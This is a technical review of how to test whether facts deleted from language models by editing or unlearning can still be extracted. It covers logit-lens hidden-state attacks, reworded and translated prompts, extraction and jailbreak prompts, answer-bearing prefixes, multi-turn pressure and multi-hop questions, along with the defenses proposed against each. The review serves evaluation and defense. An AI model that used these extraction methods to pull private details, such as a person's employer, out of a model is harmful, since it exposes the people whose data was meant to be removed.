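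Patil and colleagues used the answer to make the rewordings, which gave this attack some help. They passed the paraphrasing model the whole sentence, including the answer, kept only the rewordings that still ended with the answer, and then removed the answer. An attacker who doesn't know where Velden works can't do that. The procedure suits a data owner who is checking a deletion, but it may overstate what an outsider could achieve by rewording the prompt without the answer, which the study didn't try.

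### What the attacks recovered from GPT-J

Patil and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-J, with 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. They kept only facts whose answers had a probability of at least 0.02 under GPT-J before the edit. They deleted one fact at a time, with ROME at layer 6 or MEMIT at layers 5 to 7, and then attacked the edited model. To measure damage to other knowledge, they tested accuracy after each edit on 100 random facts and, for CounterFact, on neighboring prompts with the same relation and the same true answer.

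After a ROME edit with the Empty Response objective on CounterFact, 20 guesses recovered the deleted answer 37.7 percent of the time with the probability delta attack, 36.8 percent with head projection and 29.0 percent with input rephrasing. With 587 facts, the margin of error on these figures is about four percentage points either way. The attacks succeeded this often even though the edit had worked as intended on the direct prompt, with a Rewrite Score of 99.6 out of 100. For Empty Response, that score measures how close the probability of the new reply, "dummy", has come to 1, so all other tokens shared less than half a percent of the probability on average.

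A single guess from the probability delta attack was right 18 percent of the time. Its success rate hardly rose after 20 guesses, whereas leak@k on TOFU was still rising at 128 replies.

These percentages are easier to judge next to the success of the same attacks on an unedited model. Two failed edits in an appendix to Patil and colleagues' paper approximate that baseline, though the paper didn't set out to measure it. Both edits used constrained fine-tuning, which trains the same matrix that ROME edits while limiting how far the weights can move. Their Rewrite Scores were 0.17 and 0.00 out of 100, so they had done practically nothing. Against those models, head projection recovered about 99 percent of the answers, probability delta 97 percent and input rephrasing 76 percent. After the ROME edit, each attack succeeded only 37 to 39 percent as often, so the edit did make most of the facts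 harder to extract. The reduction was similar for all three attacks, although two rely on hidden states and the third uses only questions put to the model.

With the Empty Response objective, the most successful attack was head projection against MEMIT on zsRE, which recovered 88.6 percent of the answers. Attacks generally did better against MEMIT than against ROME, and Patil and colleagues offer two explanations. Spreading an edit over several layers may leave more traces, or MEMIT may have changed the model less. Some evidence supports the second explanation. MEMIT's Rewrite Score in that setting was 91.3, compared with 99.8 for ROME, and on CounterFact, MEMIT with Empty Response lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by 1.0 point, compared with 3.8 for ROME. A fair comparison of the two methods would need edits of equal strength, which the study doesn't have.

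### Defenses that cover the middle layers

If the answer survives in intermediate layers, an edit can try to delete it there too. Patil and colleagues proposed two objectives for this. The *head projection defense* penalizes the model whenever the deleted answer gets near the top of a layer's list:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\max\big(0,\; D^{(l)}_{\text{answer}} - D^{(l)}_{k} + m\big)$$

Here $D^{(l)}_{\text{answer}}$ is the answer's logit-lens probability at layer $l$, $D^{(l)}_{k}$ is the probability of the token in $k$-th place, and $m$ is a safety margin. The penalty is zero once the answer is below $k$-th place by at least $m$. The *max-entropy defense* instead makes the whole list at each layer as even as possible by maximizing

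$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{y} D^{(l)}_{y}\log D^{(l)}_{y}$$

where $y$ runs over the vocabulary. On GPT-J, both covered the layers used in the attacks and all later ones. Ecosyste.ms' *Information Deletion Attacks and Defenses* (2023), a catalogue copy of the instructions for the study's code, shows that both run together with Fact Erasure rather than replacing it.

The *input rephrasing defense* against the black-box attack applies Fact Erasure to the original prompt and five rewordings of it at once. The table gives results for ROME on CounterFact with 20 guesses. All figures are percentages except in the last column, which gives the loss of accuracy on neighboring facts in percentage points.

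| Objective | Head projection attack | Probability delta attack | Input rephrasing attack | Damage to neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| Empty Response | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| Error Injection | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Head projection defense | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 6.4 |
| Max-entropy defense | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| Input rephrasing defense | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |

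Rewording attacks succeed less often against Error Injection than against any other objective, while hidden-state attacks succeed more often. A model edited this way may confidently answer "Harbour School" while its middle layers still contain "Northgate Clinic" about as plainly as before the edit. A tester who only asked questions would therefore rank Error Injection as the best objective for removing the fact.

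The head projection defense worked well against the attack it was designed for, but the probability delta attack still succeeded 20 percent of the time, and 57 percent of the time on zsRE. The defense only has to keep the answer out of the top ranks, so the answer's probability can still rise sharply from one layer to the next without the answer reaching them. The max-entropy defense held up against both attacks, which succeeded 2.9 and 2.4 percent of the time on zsRE, probably because it makes it hard for any token to stand out.

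That success was specific to ROME. With MEMIT, the max-entropy defense reduced the success rates of the two white-box attacks only a little compared with plain Fact Erasure, from 39 and 46 percent to 34 and 39 percent on CounterFact, and from 43 and 42 percent to 40 and 38 percent on zsRE.

Even with ROME, where the success rate dropped from 38 to about 2 percent, a person with the weights has a better than 2 percent chance of recovering the answer, because they can also send prompts, and rewording still recovered it 28 percent of the time. Both white-box attacks read the hidden states for the direct prompt, which the edit had flattened. The study doesn't include an attack that reads the hidden states for a reworded prompt, though an attacker would have good reason to try it.

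The input rephrasing defense protected only against the exact rewordings used in the edit. With ROME or MEMIT, it did no better than plain Fact Erasure against the rephrasing attack on any model. A more forceful edit lowered the attack's success rate, but it also lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on random facts and 27.8 points on neighboring ones. A company that deleted Velden's employer from a model this way might find that it had also deleted the employers of many of her colleagues.

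Adding reworded questions to the edit worked better in a later study. Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, deleted the answers to 500 questions about images from LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers such questions. They trained a rank-one change to one layer instead of using ROME. With Fact Erasure alone, the head projection attack recovered 30.0 percent of the answers, and putting a jailbreak prompt before the question recovered 39.0 percent. When they added lightly reworded questions to the edit, the two rates fell to 15.9 and 23.7 percent, with almost no extra damage to other answers. So training on one kind of rewording can help against another kind. With the head projection defense instead, the rates were 3.6 and 10.1 percent, whereas on GPT-J that defense had hardly affected the rephrasing attack. The two studies used different models,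 data and editing methods, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

### How much of the 38 percent is guessing?

Some of the recovered answers would probably have appeared on the list even if the model had never learned the fact. In the University of Madrid example, the prompt contains "Madrid", so a model that never learned anything about the university could still guess "Spain". To separate memory from guessing, a tester needs the success rate on a reference model. Patil and colleagues don't report this rate in the main text or the appendices.

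The missing rate affects how to interpret the low figures as well as the high ones. Suppose the attacks would succeed 10 percent of the time against a model that never learned the facts. Then the 38 percent would include a good number of lucky guesses, and the 2 percent after the max-entropy defense would be suspiciously low. A flattened list of tokens doesn't contain the obvious candidates, such as the names of countries after "is in", so an attacker is less likely to find the answer there than in the list from a model that never learned it.

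However, lucky guessing is unlikely to explain all the successes. An 18 percent success rate with one guess would be hard to get by luck unless a few common answers accounted for many of the facts. The attacker also has far fewer than 20 serious guesses, because many of the 20 entries on a head projection list are repeats or words like "the".

### Other models

Patil and colleagues repeated the CounterFact experiments on GPT2-XL, which dates from 2019, and on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023. These are the ROME results with 20 guesses, in percent:

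| Model and objective | Head projection attack | Probability delta attack | Input rephrasing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, Fact Erasure | 35.6 | 40.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT2-XL, Empty Response | 28.1 | 34.3 | 5.6 |
| GPT2-XL, max-entropy | 6.3 | 41.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2, Fact Erasure | 15.9 | 26.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2, Empty Response | 62.1 | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2, max-entropy | 3.1 | 4.6 | 52.9 |

On all three models and under every objective, at least one attack recovered more than a quarter of the answers, but not always the same one. Rewording recovered about 5 percent of the answers from GPT2-XL and more than half from Llama 2. The max-entropy defense gave no protection against the probability delta attack on GPT2-XL. A tester who had tried only rewording on GPT2-XL, or only hidden-state attacks on Llama 2 after the max-entropy defense, would have concluded that the deletion had nearly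 worked.

ROME didn't work as well on Llama 2, even after Patil and colleagues adjusted its settings. The Rewrite Score for Empty Response was only 74.6, so the 62 percent partly reflects an incomplete edit. Fact Erasure and max-entropy scored 98.5 and 99.3, but rewording still recovered more than half the answers. Those edits also lowered accuracy on neighboring facts by 16 to 17 points.

All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages probably won't carry over to current ones, and it isn't clear whether the attacks would succeed more or less often. In the LLaVA experiments, they succeeded less often on the 13-billion-parameter version than on the 7-billion-parameter one, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence of a trend.

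### When the logit lens finds nothing

A successful white-box attack shows that the answer is still accessible. A failed one is harder to interpret because the logit lens misses some information. It assumes that a middle layer represents a token in the same way as the last layer, which isn't always true. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for several families of models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the last word of the input. Someone who used it to test an edit of BLOOM might find no trace of the deleted answer, but might have found none before the edit either.

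Their alternative, the *tuned lens*, learns a correction for each layer before it applies the model's output matrix:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ and the offset $b_l$ are trained on ordinary text to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens on every model tested, and a lens trained on one model also worked well on a fine-tuned version of it. An attacker could therefore probably train the lens on the original model and use it to read the edited one. Patil and colleagues used only the logit lens.

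A model can retain knowledge even when tests find no trace of it at any layer. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes tests on models that had unlearned hazardous information. One group leaked information from the middle layers when attackers used the logit lens, while another resisted at every layer. Fine-tuning on a few relevant examples restored the knowledge in the resistant group too.

### From one public token to a private address

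Patil and colleagues used public facts with single-token answers because it's easy to check whether one token is on a list. Public facts may be harder to delete than private ones, since the training text probably repeats them many times and connects them to many other facts. A fact about Mara Velden that appeared on one staff page would have less repetition and fewer connections, so it might be easier to delete. This is a guess that these experiments can't confirm or rule out.

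The restriction to one token matters more for an e-mail address. If the address has eight tokens and the attacker has 20 candidates for each, there are $20^8$ combinations, or about 26 billion. If each token independently had a 38 percent chance of being among its 20 candidates, all eight would be there only about 0.04 percent of the time, so by this arithmetic a long address looks safe.

But the tokens of a memorized string aren't independent, and in the Pythia example from Hayes and colleagues, only a single wrong token stopped the recitation. If an edit suppresses only the start of Velden's address, an attacker who recovers "mv" from the middle layers can add it to the prompt and let the model continue. Patil and colleagues suggest that the logit lens could produce longer answers one token at a time, but they didn't test this. *REVS* (2024) later used versions of both white-box attacks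 to test unlearning of e-mail addresses and social security numbers.

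## Does the removal hold when the question is reworded or given context?

A fact that is absent from 1,000 replies to one prompt may appear in the first reply to another. People who want to know where Mara Velden works won't all type "Mara Velden works at". They may reword the question or add context that the original prompt didn't contain.

| Kind of change | Variation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | Synonym | "Mara Velden is employed by" |
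| Same request | Word order | "The employer of Mara Velden is" |
| Same request | Question instead of completion | "Where does Mara Velden work?" |
| Same request | Another language | "Mara Velden arbeitet bei" |
| Added information | Partial cue | "Mara Velden works at a clinic whose name begins with N. It is" |
| Added information | Earlier conversation | Several questions about health care in her town, then the question about her |
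| Added information | The answer itself | "Is Northgate Clinic Mara Velden's employer? Mara Velden works at" |

If the model still answers "Northgate Clinic" when testers use a synonym or translate the question, the edit doesn't cover an ordinary way of asking. A leak after a partial cue is harder to interpret because the cue may have helped the model produce the answer, so testers need to give a reference model the same cue and compare the two leak rates.

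### Why an edit to one prompt can miss another

ROME computes its key at the last token of the subject's name, so the words after the name can't affect it. "Mara Velden works at" and "Mara Velden is employed by" therefore produce the same key, and the edited layer returns the same new value. The second prompt can still leak her employer, because the editor chose that value for its effect after "works at", and later attention layers may extract something different from it when the prompt ends in "employed by". "The employer of Mara Velden is" puts different words before her name, which changes the key, so the edit may apply only in part.

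In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much keys in Llama 2 change with the prompt, using 100 facts from CounterFact. They scored each key's similarity to the original as $k^\top C^{-1}k_*$, the overlap that sets the strength of a ROME edit, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Rewording the subject's name (from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", for example) generally lowered the score to below 0.4. When they added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Sun and colleagues had found very similar hidden states across prompts, but their prompts all used the same form of the name.

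Suppose that before the edit, "Northgate" leads "Harbour" by 3 points in the model's final scores, where each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At full strength, the edit shifts the difference by 8 points, which puts "Harbour" 5 points ahead and makes it about 150 times as likely as "Northgate". If a new wording lowers the key similarity to 0.4 and the later layers pass the change on proportionally, the shift is only 3.2 points and the two names are almost equally likely. At a similarity of 0.3, the shift is 2.4 points and "Northgate" is still ahead.

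A stronger edit would cover more wordings but do more damage where keys overlap, as Yan and colleagues found for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. To address this, they added a module that learns to map different forms of a name to a common key. It raised success on their robustness tests by up to 66.4 percentage points, though the tests covered replaced facts rather than deleted ones.

### When the prompt contains the old answer

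Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, use the term *superficial editing* for edits that work on the direct prompt but fail when certain text comes before it. They tried three kinds of text, which they call attack prefixes:

- a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia article, at most three sentences long;
- the old answer repeated several times;
- a yes-or-no question that contains the whole fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

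The prefix and the direct prompt together make an *attack probe*. The main measure is the share of probes for which the edited model gives the old answer. A second measure is the share for which the old answer is more probable than the new one.

They tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and on Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion, using facts from CounterFact and zsRE. The table gives the results, in percent, for four of the methods on Llama 3 and CounterFact. MEND trains a separate network to calculate the weight changes. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, restricts the weight changes to protect other stored facts. The efficacy column covers the facts used with the Wikipedia summaries.

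| Method | Efficacy | Old answer after Wikipedia summary | Old answer after repetition | Old answer after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 98.3 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaEdit passed the standard test on every fact but returned the old answer on 72.5 percent of the Wikipedia probes. Across all models, datasets and prefixes, it returned the old answer 23 to 73 percent of the time.

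Every probe contains the answer, so none of these figures is a general extraction rate. Anyone who can write "Is Northgate Clinic Mara Velden's employer?" already suspects that she works there. A model with no information about her might also continue with "Northgate Clinic" by repeating a name that appears several times in the prompt. Xie and colleagues didn't run a control that used the same prefixes with a false employer, such as Eastfield Clinic. If the model named Eastfield just as often, the reversions would show only that prefixes influence its output. If it named Northgate much more often, an attacker with a list of 20 possible employers could use the yes-or-no question to find the right one.

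They also chose facts that the unedited model knew, edited each with ROME, and kept only the probes that brought back the old answer. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and combined the three sets. AlphaEdit wasn't used in the selection, but it was tested only on probes that had already worked against a similar method. Its 72.5 percent reversion rate is consistent with 66 reversions on 91 probes. If those 91 were kept from 1,000 attempts, the rate over all 1,000 could be as low as 6.6 percent. The selected set is still useful for showing that many reversions can occur even when efficacy is 100 percent, and for comparing methods that weren't used to select it.

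Xie and colleagues trace the reversions to attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, in the later part of the model. They switched off the heads whose output pointed most clearly to the old answer. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's average probability after an attack prefix from 57 to 36 percent. The result shows that the heads contribute to the reversion, but not where they get the answer. Switching off a head could have the same effect whether it retrieves Northgate Clinic from stored knowledge or copies it from the prompt.

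### Five ways to ask about the same author

A broader test comes from Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, who used it to evaluate an unlearning method of the same name. Cascade dampens the parts of the model that respond most to the private data, makes the hidden states for that data harder to tell apart, and lowers the probability of the answers. The test starts from the 400 TOFU questions about the 20 authors to be forgotten and asks for each fact in five ways:

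- **Original**: the benchmark's own question.
- **Paraphrase**: a rewording by a language model.
- **Indirect**: a general request such as "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa".
- **Clue**: a question with its last quarter blanked out, or a request to fill in what is missing.
- **Extraction**: an open demand, such as "I am testing memorization. Please reproduce the exact answer to this question".

Each fact has one original prompt, one paraphrase, and three prompts of each other type, for a total of 11 prompts per fact and 4,400 replies per model. A reply counts as an exact recovery if it contains the correct answer or a known variant of it. The overlap score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the reply.

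| Model | Exact recovery, extraction | Exact recovery, mean of other four types | Overlap, extraction | Overlap, mean of other four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.8% | 7.2% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Retrained | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| SimNPO | 9.4% | 4.4% | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| RMU | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| PDU | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Cascade | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

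PDU, which the earlier experiments didn't include, lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while capping the damage to other answers. In every model that leaked, extraction prompts recovered more than the other prompt types did. SimNPO was a notable failure, since the model edited with it still gave about half as many exact answers as the original.

The low percentages for the other methods are limited evidence of removal, because a reply can reveal a fact without passing the exact-match test. TOFU's answers are mostly full sentences, and a reply passes only if it contains the whole sentence. Even the original model, which had trained on all 400 answers, passed only 17.8 percent of the time on extraction prompts and 7.2 percent on the other prompts. The overlap score gives credit for partial matches, but Cascade scores far below the retrained model, which was not trained on these authors.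 Many of Cascade's replies are refusals such as "I'm not sure I can help with that", which share few words with any answer.

A model can refuse to answer a question and still retain the information. The Cascade model declined to name an author born in Seoul, but it correctly replied "Tae-ho Park" when the prompt said that the user was testing memorization and wanted the exact answer. Yu and colleagues also trained a model simply to refuse these questions. Its replies had an overlap of only 0.03 with the answers, but it still gave the right answer an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.16 for Cascade.

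Some of the five prompt types also do less than their names suggest. A "clue" prompt blanks out the end of the question, so it gives less information and can be harder to answer than the original. An indirect prompt may never lead to the fact being tested, and it always contains the author's name, which is the answer to some questions.

### Other languages

A model can learn about Mara Velden from an English staff page and answer a question about her in German. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning also carries over from one language to another. They invented 200 people, wrote 19 questions about each, and translated the 3,800 questions into nine other languages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the facts in eight of the ten languages, then applied unlearning to some of those facts in the same eight. They used Spanish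 and Afrikaans only for testing.

Their *Knowledge Persistence Score* starts from the facts that the model can no longer give in one language, $l_1$, and asks how many it still gives in another, $l_2$:

$$\frac{\text{number of facts wrong in } l_1 \text{ and right in } l_2}{\text{number of facts wrong in } l_1}$$

The score then averages this share over the comparison languages. After NPO had removed 3 percent of the facts, an average of 17 percent of those that seemed forgotten in English were still available in each of the other seven training languages. The share that survived in at least one of the seven must be at least 17 percent and is probably higher. For a tester who worked only in Tamil or only in Hebrew, the score was 44 percent. When the model had to forget only 1 percent of the facts, the score was 7 percent for English and 17 percent for Tamil.

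Some of the difference between languages may have nothing to do with unlearning. The score counts a fact as forgotten in Tamil whenever the Tamil answer is wrong, even if the model couldn't answer the question in Tamil before unlearning. This is less of a problem for the English result, since English is probably the model's best language.

Facts that seemed forgotten in English were still available in Spanish and Afrikaans about 5 percent of the time. That rate is low, but the unlearning was less precise in those languages. Hwang and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen deleted fact looked more forgotten than a randomly chosen retained one, so a score of 0.5 means no difference. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the facts, NPO scored 0.99 in the training languages and 0.70 in the two new ones. Both new languages are Indo-European, like English, and the result might be worse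 for a more distant language.

### Earlier turns of a conversation

Most tests ask each question in a new conversation. A user who asks where Mara Velden works and is told "Harbour School" can reply, "Are you sure?" Pan and Wang (2026) tried this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, on models that had unlearned the biology questions in WMDP. These questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy.

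After NPO, a Llama 3 model answered 24.9 percent of questions correctly. Pan and Wang then asked it to reconsider, without telling it whether it had been right, and its accuracy rose to 47.8 percent. Only 26 percent of its answers changed, so nearly all the changes were from wrong to right. The same request slightly lowered the accuracy of the original model, from 66.9 to 65.5 percent. Zephyr, the second model in the study, hardly improved when asked to reconsider after NPO, going from 24.7 to 25.1 percent.

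In another version, they told the model that its answer was wrong and removed that option. A random guess among the remaining three would be right 33 percent of the time. The Llama model was right in 60 percent of these cases, so it had clearly kept some knowledge. RMU left less to recover. Accuracy was 37 percent when an option was removed, and asking the model to reconsider brought no gain.

They also put several unrelated questions before the test question, with feedback after each. Sociology questions raised the NPO model's biology score from 25.3 to 31.8 percent. However, NPO had badly damaged this model, which scored 27.7 percent on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, compared with 57.4 for the original. The sociology questions raised its MMLU score too, to 35.8 percent, so some of the biology gain may be a recovered ability to handle multiple-choice questions. For the RMU model,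 earlier questions about biology cut the MMLU score from 55.2 to 23.0 percent, so a low leak rate in such a conversation is weak evidence of removal.

These experiments concern hazardous knowledge, and a question about Mara Velden's employer wouldn't normally come with four answer options. But they show that a test can miss stored knowledge if it stops after the first reply.

### A question inside an image

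Models that accept images can read a question from a screenshot. In *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used images to ask questions about invented people to versions of Gemma 4 that had unlearned 5 percent of the private data. They also typed adversarial prompts designed to make the model reveal the answers. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, and that share as a percentage of the original model's.

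| Model | Adversarial prompt | Relative to original | Question in image | Relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4% | 100% | 29.4% | 100% |
| SMFA | 57.5% | 72% | 17.2% | 59% |
| UNDIAL | 37.3% | 47% | 18.3% | 62% |
| ASU | 27.9% | 35% | 12.8% | 43% |
| IDK | 12.4% | 16% | 8.0% | 27% |
| FPD | 8.2% | 10% | 9.2% | 31% |

IDK and SMFA train the model to refuse. UNDIAL, ASU and FPD train it to imitate a copy of the original model with weakened private answers, and each method weakens them differently.

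Relative to the original model's success rate, four of the five methods reduced recovery less for images than for typed prompts. FPD, for example, cut successes by 90 percent with adversarial prompts but by only 69 percent with images. Images still had a lower success rate than typed prompts against every method except FPD, but the original model had answered only 29.4 percent of the image questions. The comparison is approximate because the totals don't show whether the unlearned model succeeded on the same questions as the original.

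### Choosing the rewordings for a test

A reworded question should ask for the same fact as the original. "Where did Mara Velden work before?" has a different answer, so a model that doesn't say "Northgate Clinic" may still hold the information. Automatic rewording and translation can introduce such changes unnoticed. Hwang and colleagues translated each question back into English, had a model compare it with the original, and revised it until a human annotator agreed that the meaning was the same.

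The prompt must not disclose the answer, even partly. "Which clinic employs Mara Velden?" reveals that she works at a clinic, which rules out every school and office in town. In a prompt for her e-mail address, the opening "mv" would be a large hint. Prompts that contain such hints are worth testing, but in a separate set.

The unedited model must be able to answer each wording. Otherwise, a failure after the edit can't be attributed to the edit. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the original model named the author Rajeev Majumdar when asked directly, but answered "Agatha Christie" to an extraction prompt. Testers should run every wording several times before the edit, with any earlier turns or images, and keep those that produce the answer reasonably often. They should settle the list before seeing any of the edited model's replies, because keeping only wordings that still elicit the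 information after the edit would repeat the selection problem in the superficial-editing data.

Finally, the test needs prompts that differ from those used in the edit by more than a word or two. Patil and colleagues' rephrasing defense worked only for the exact rewordings in the edit, so testing it on those alone would have made it look much better than it was. If an edit used English questions about Mara Velden's "employer", the held-out set should include unfinished sentences and German questions, not just the same questions with "workplace" instead.

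## Can the removed fact be reached through related facts?

Someone who wants to know where Mara Velden works doesn't have to ask about her employer. A *multi-hop query* is a question whose answer depends on at least two facts, so it may reveal a deleted association through facts the edit didn't change. Suppose Northgate Clinic is in the town of Corbury, Mara Velden chairs the Corbury chess club, and she shares an office with Jonas Reik, who also works at the clinic.

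| Case | Question | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Middle step | "In which town does Mara Velden work?" | Her employer (deleted) and the clinic's town |
| Description | "Where does the chair of the Corbury chess club work?" | The name of the chair and her employer (deleted) |
| Deduction | "Who shares an office with Mara Velden?", then "Where does Jonas Reik work?" | Two facts that the model was meant to keep |

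The middle-step and description questions both depend on the deleted association, so a correct answer to either is evidence that it survived, unless the model guessed or found a shortcut. The answer to the middle-step question reveals only a town, but if Corbury has just one clinic, the town may be enough for someone who knows her profession to identify the clinic. In the deduction case, the association may be gone, and the user works it out from the other two facts.

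### From testing edits to testing deletions

Researchers first used multi-hop questions to check whether an edit spreads to related facts. If an editor changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" For *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built more than 9,000 such test items from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each item has a chain of two to four facts, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. They kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall individually, and they counted an item as correct if the model correctly answered any of three wordings of the question.

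After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the new fact 88.3 percent of the time when asked directly, but its accuracy on the multi-hop items fell from 40.5 percent to 7.4 percent. Prompting the edited model to write out its reasoning raised its multi-hop accuracy to 19.9 percent. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), also tests how edits affect related facts.

These tests check for the new answer, whereas a deletion test has to check for the old one. An edited model that names neither Boris Johnson's wife nor Rishi Sunak's fails the MQuAKE item without leaking anything. So the drop to 7.4 percent shows that ROME edits carry over poorly to related facts, but not how often the model still gave the old answer.

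ROME edits are especially likely to fail on description questions because the edit depends on a key computed from Mara Velden's name. "Where does the chair of the Corbury chess club work?" doesn't contain that name. If the model identifies the chair only after the edited layer, it may retrieve her employer from layers that the edit didn't change. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore separates two-hop questions by the position of the edited fact, which comes first in 240 questions and second in 359.

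Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) turned MQuAKE into a deletion test in *Breaking Chains*. They discarded the replacement facts, had models unlearn some of the original facts, and asked multi-hop questions that depended on the unlearned ones. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the correct answer ranked first. The models unlearned 5 percent of the data, or 523 facts, through NPO combined with ordinary training on facts to be retained.

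| Model | Direct questions, deleted facts | Multi-hop questions, deleted facts | Multi-hop questions, retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 66.8 | 90.0 | 95.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before | 89.1 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, after | 36.6 | 88.5 | 90.2 |

The Llama result is weaker evidence because the model still answered two-thirds of the direct questions correctly, so the unlearning was evidently light. The Phi result is clearer, because accuracy on direct questions fell by more than half while accuracy on multi-hop questions rose by 7 points. Multi-hop accuracy rose by nearly 9 points on the retained facts too, so the extra training probably improved multi-hop answers in general, and deleting one fact in a chain made little difference.

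Choi and colleagues proposed a remedy called MUNCH. GPT-4o splits a multi-hop question into simple ones, the original model answers them, and the unlearned model measures how unlikely each answer is. If any answer is unlikely enough, the system refuses to reply. With MUNCH, the Llama figure fell from 90.0 to 7.4 percent for deleted facts and from 95.4 to 86.2 percent for retained facts. But MUNCH only suppresses the deleted facts, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't erase multi-hop knowledge from the weights. The company has to keep running the original model, with the private association still in it, and MUNCH also stores a list of the deleted facts to speed up the check.

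### Questions built from the model's own knowledge

A tester who writes multi-hop questions by hand will miss many of the connections that a model has learned. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, automate the work by asking the original model what it knows before any unlearning takes place. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Collect facts.** The program asks the model about a person, such as the novelist Stephen King, and converts the replies into triples like (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*).
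2. **Follow the connections.** It then asks about the names in those triples. To keep the graph manageable, it follows fewer names in each round, $b_i = b_0\alpha^i$, where $b_0$ is the number in the first round and $\alpha$ is below 1. With $b_0 = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, it follows 10 names, then 8, then about 6.
3. **Clean up.** The model rates how relevant each triple is to the person, and the program drops the irrelevant ones. It also asks whether names such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King" refer to the same person, and merges them if they do.
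4. **Write questions.** The program follows one, two or three links through the graph. A one-hop question asks for the author of *The Shining*, and a two-hop question asks for the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. A three-hop question describes Torrance as the winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel instead of naming him. Only questions that the original model answers correctly go into the test.

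Shah and colleagues applied this to well-known people from the unlearning benchmark RWKU and to the invented authors in TOFU. They tested twelve unlearning methods, including several versions of NPO and of gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Another method, *task vectors*, trains a copy of the model heavily on the facts to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. ULD trains a small assistant model on those facts and uses it to lower the scores of the unwanted answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B on RWKU.

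| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Average of twelve methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |

Leakage increased with each hop for all twelve methods. The original model was less accurate on three-hop questions, so the increase is even larger relative to its accuracy. On average, the unlearned models kept 20 percent of the original's accuracy on one-hop questions and 40 percent on three-hop questions. (The original's 84.1 percent accuracy is odd, since the test should contain only questions it could answer.) The averages for TOFU were almost the same, and two other models showed the same increase.

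Using other names for the people or things in the middle of a two-hop question raised the average from 27.0 to 29.4 percent. Asking the model to solve the question step by step hardly changed it. Besides leaving some of the targeted facts reachable, unlearning damaged facts that should have survived. Accuracy on facts one link away from the forgotten person fell from 98.9 to 61.7 percent on average.

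Some of the increase from one hop to three could come from guessing. Longer questions contain more clues, and Shah and colleagues didn't give the same questions to a model that had never learned about these people. TOFU would have made that comparison easy because its authors are fictional. The scores also combine description questions, which end at the forgotten person, with middle-step questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the author who created Jack Torrance?"

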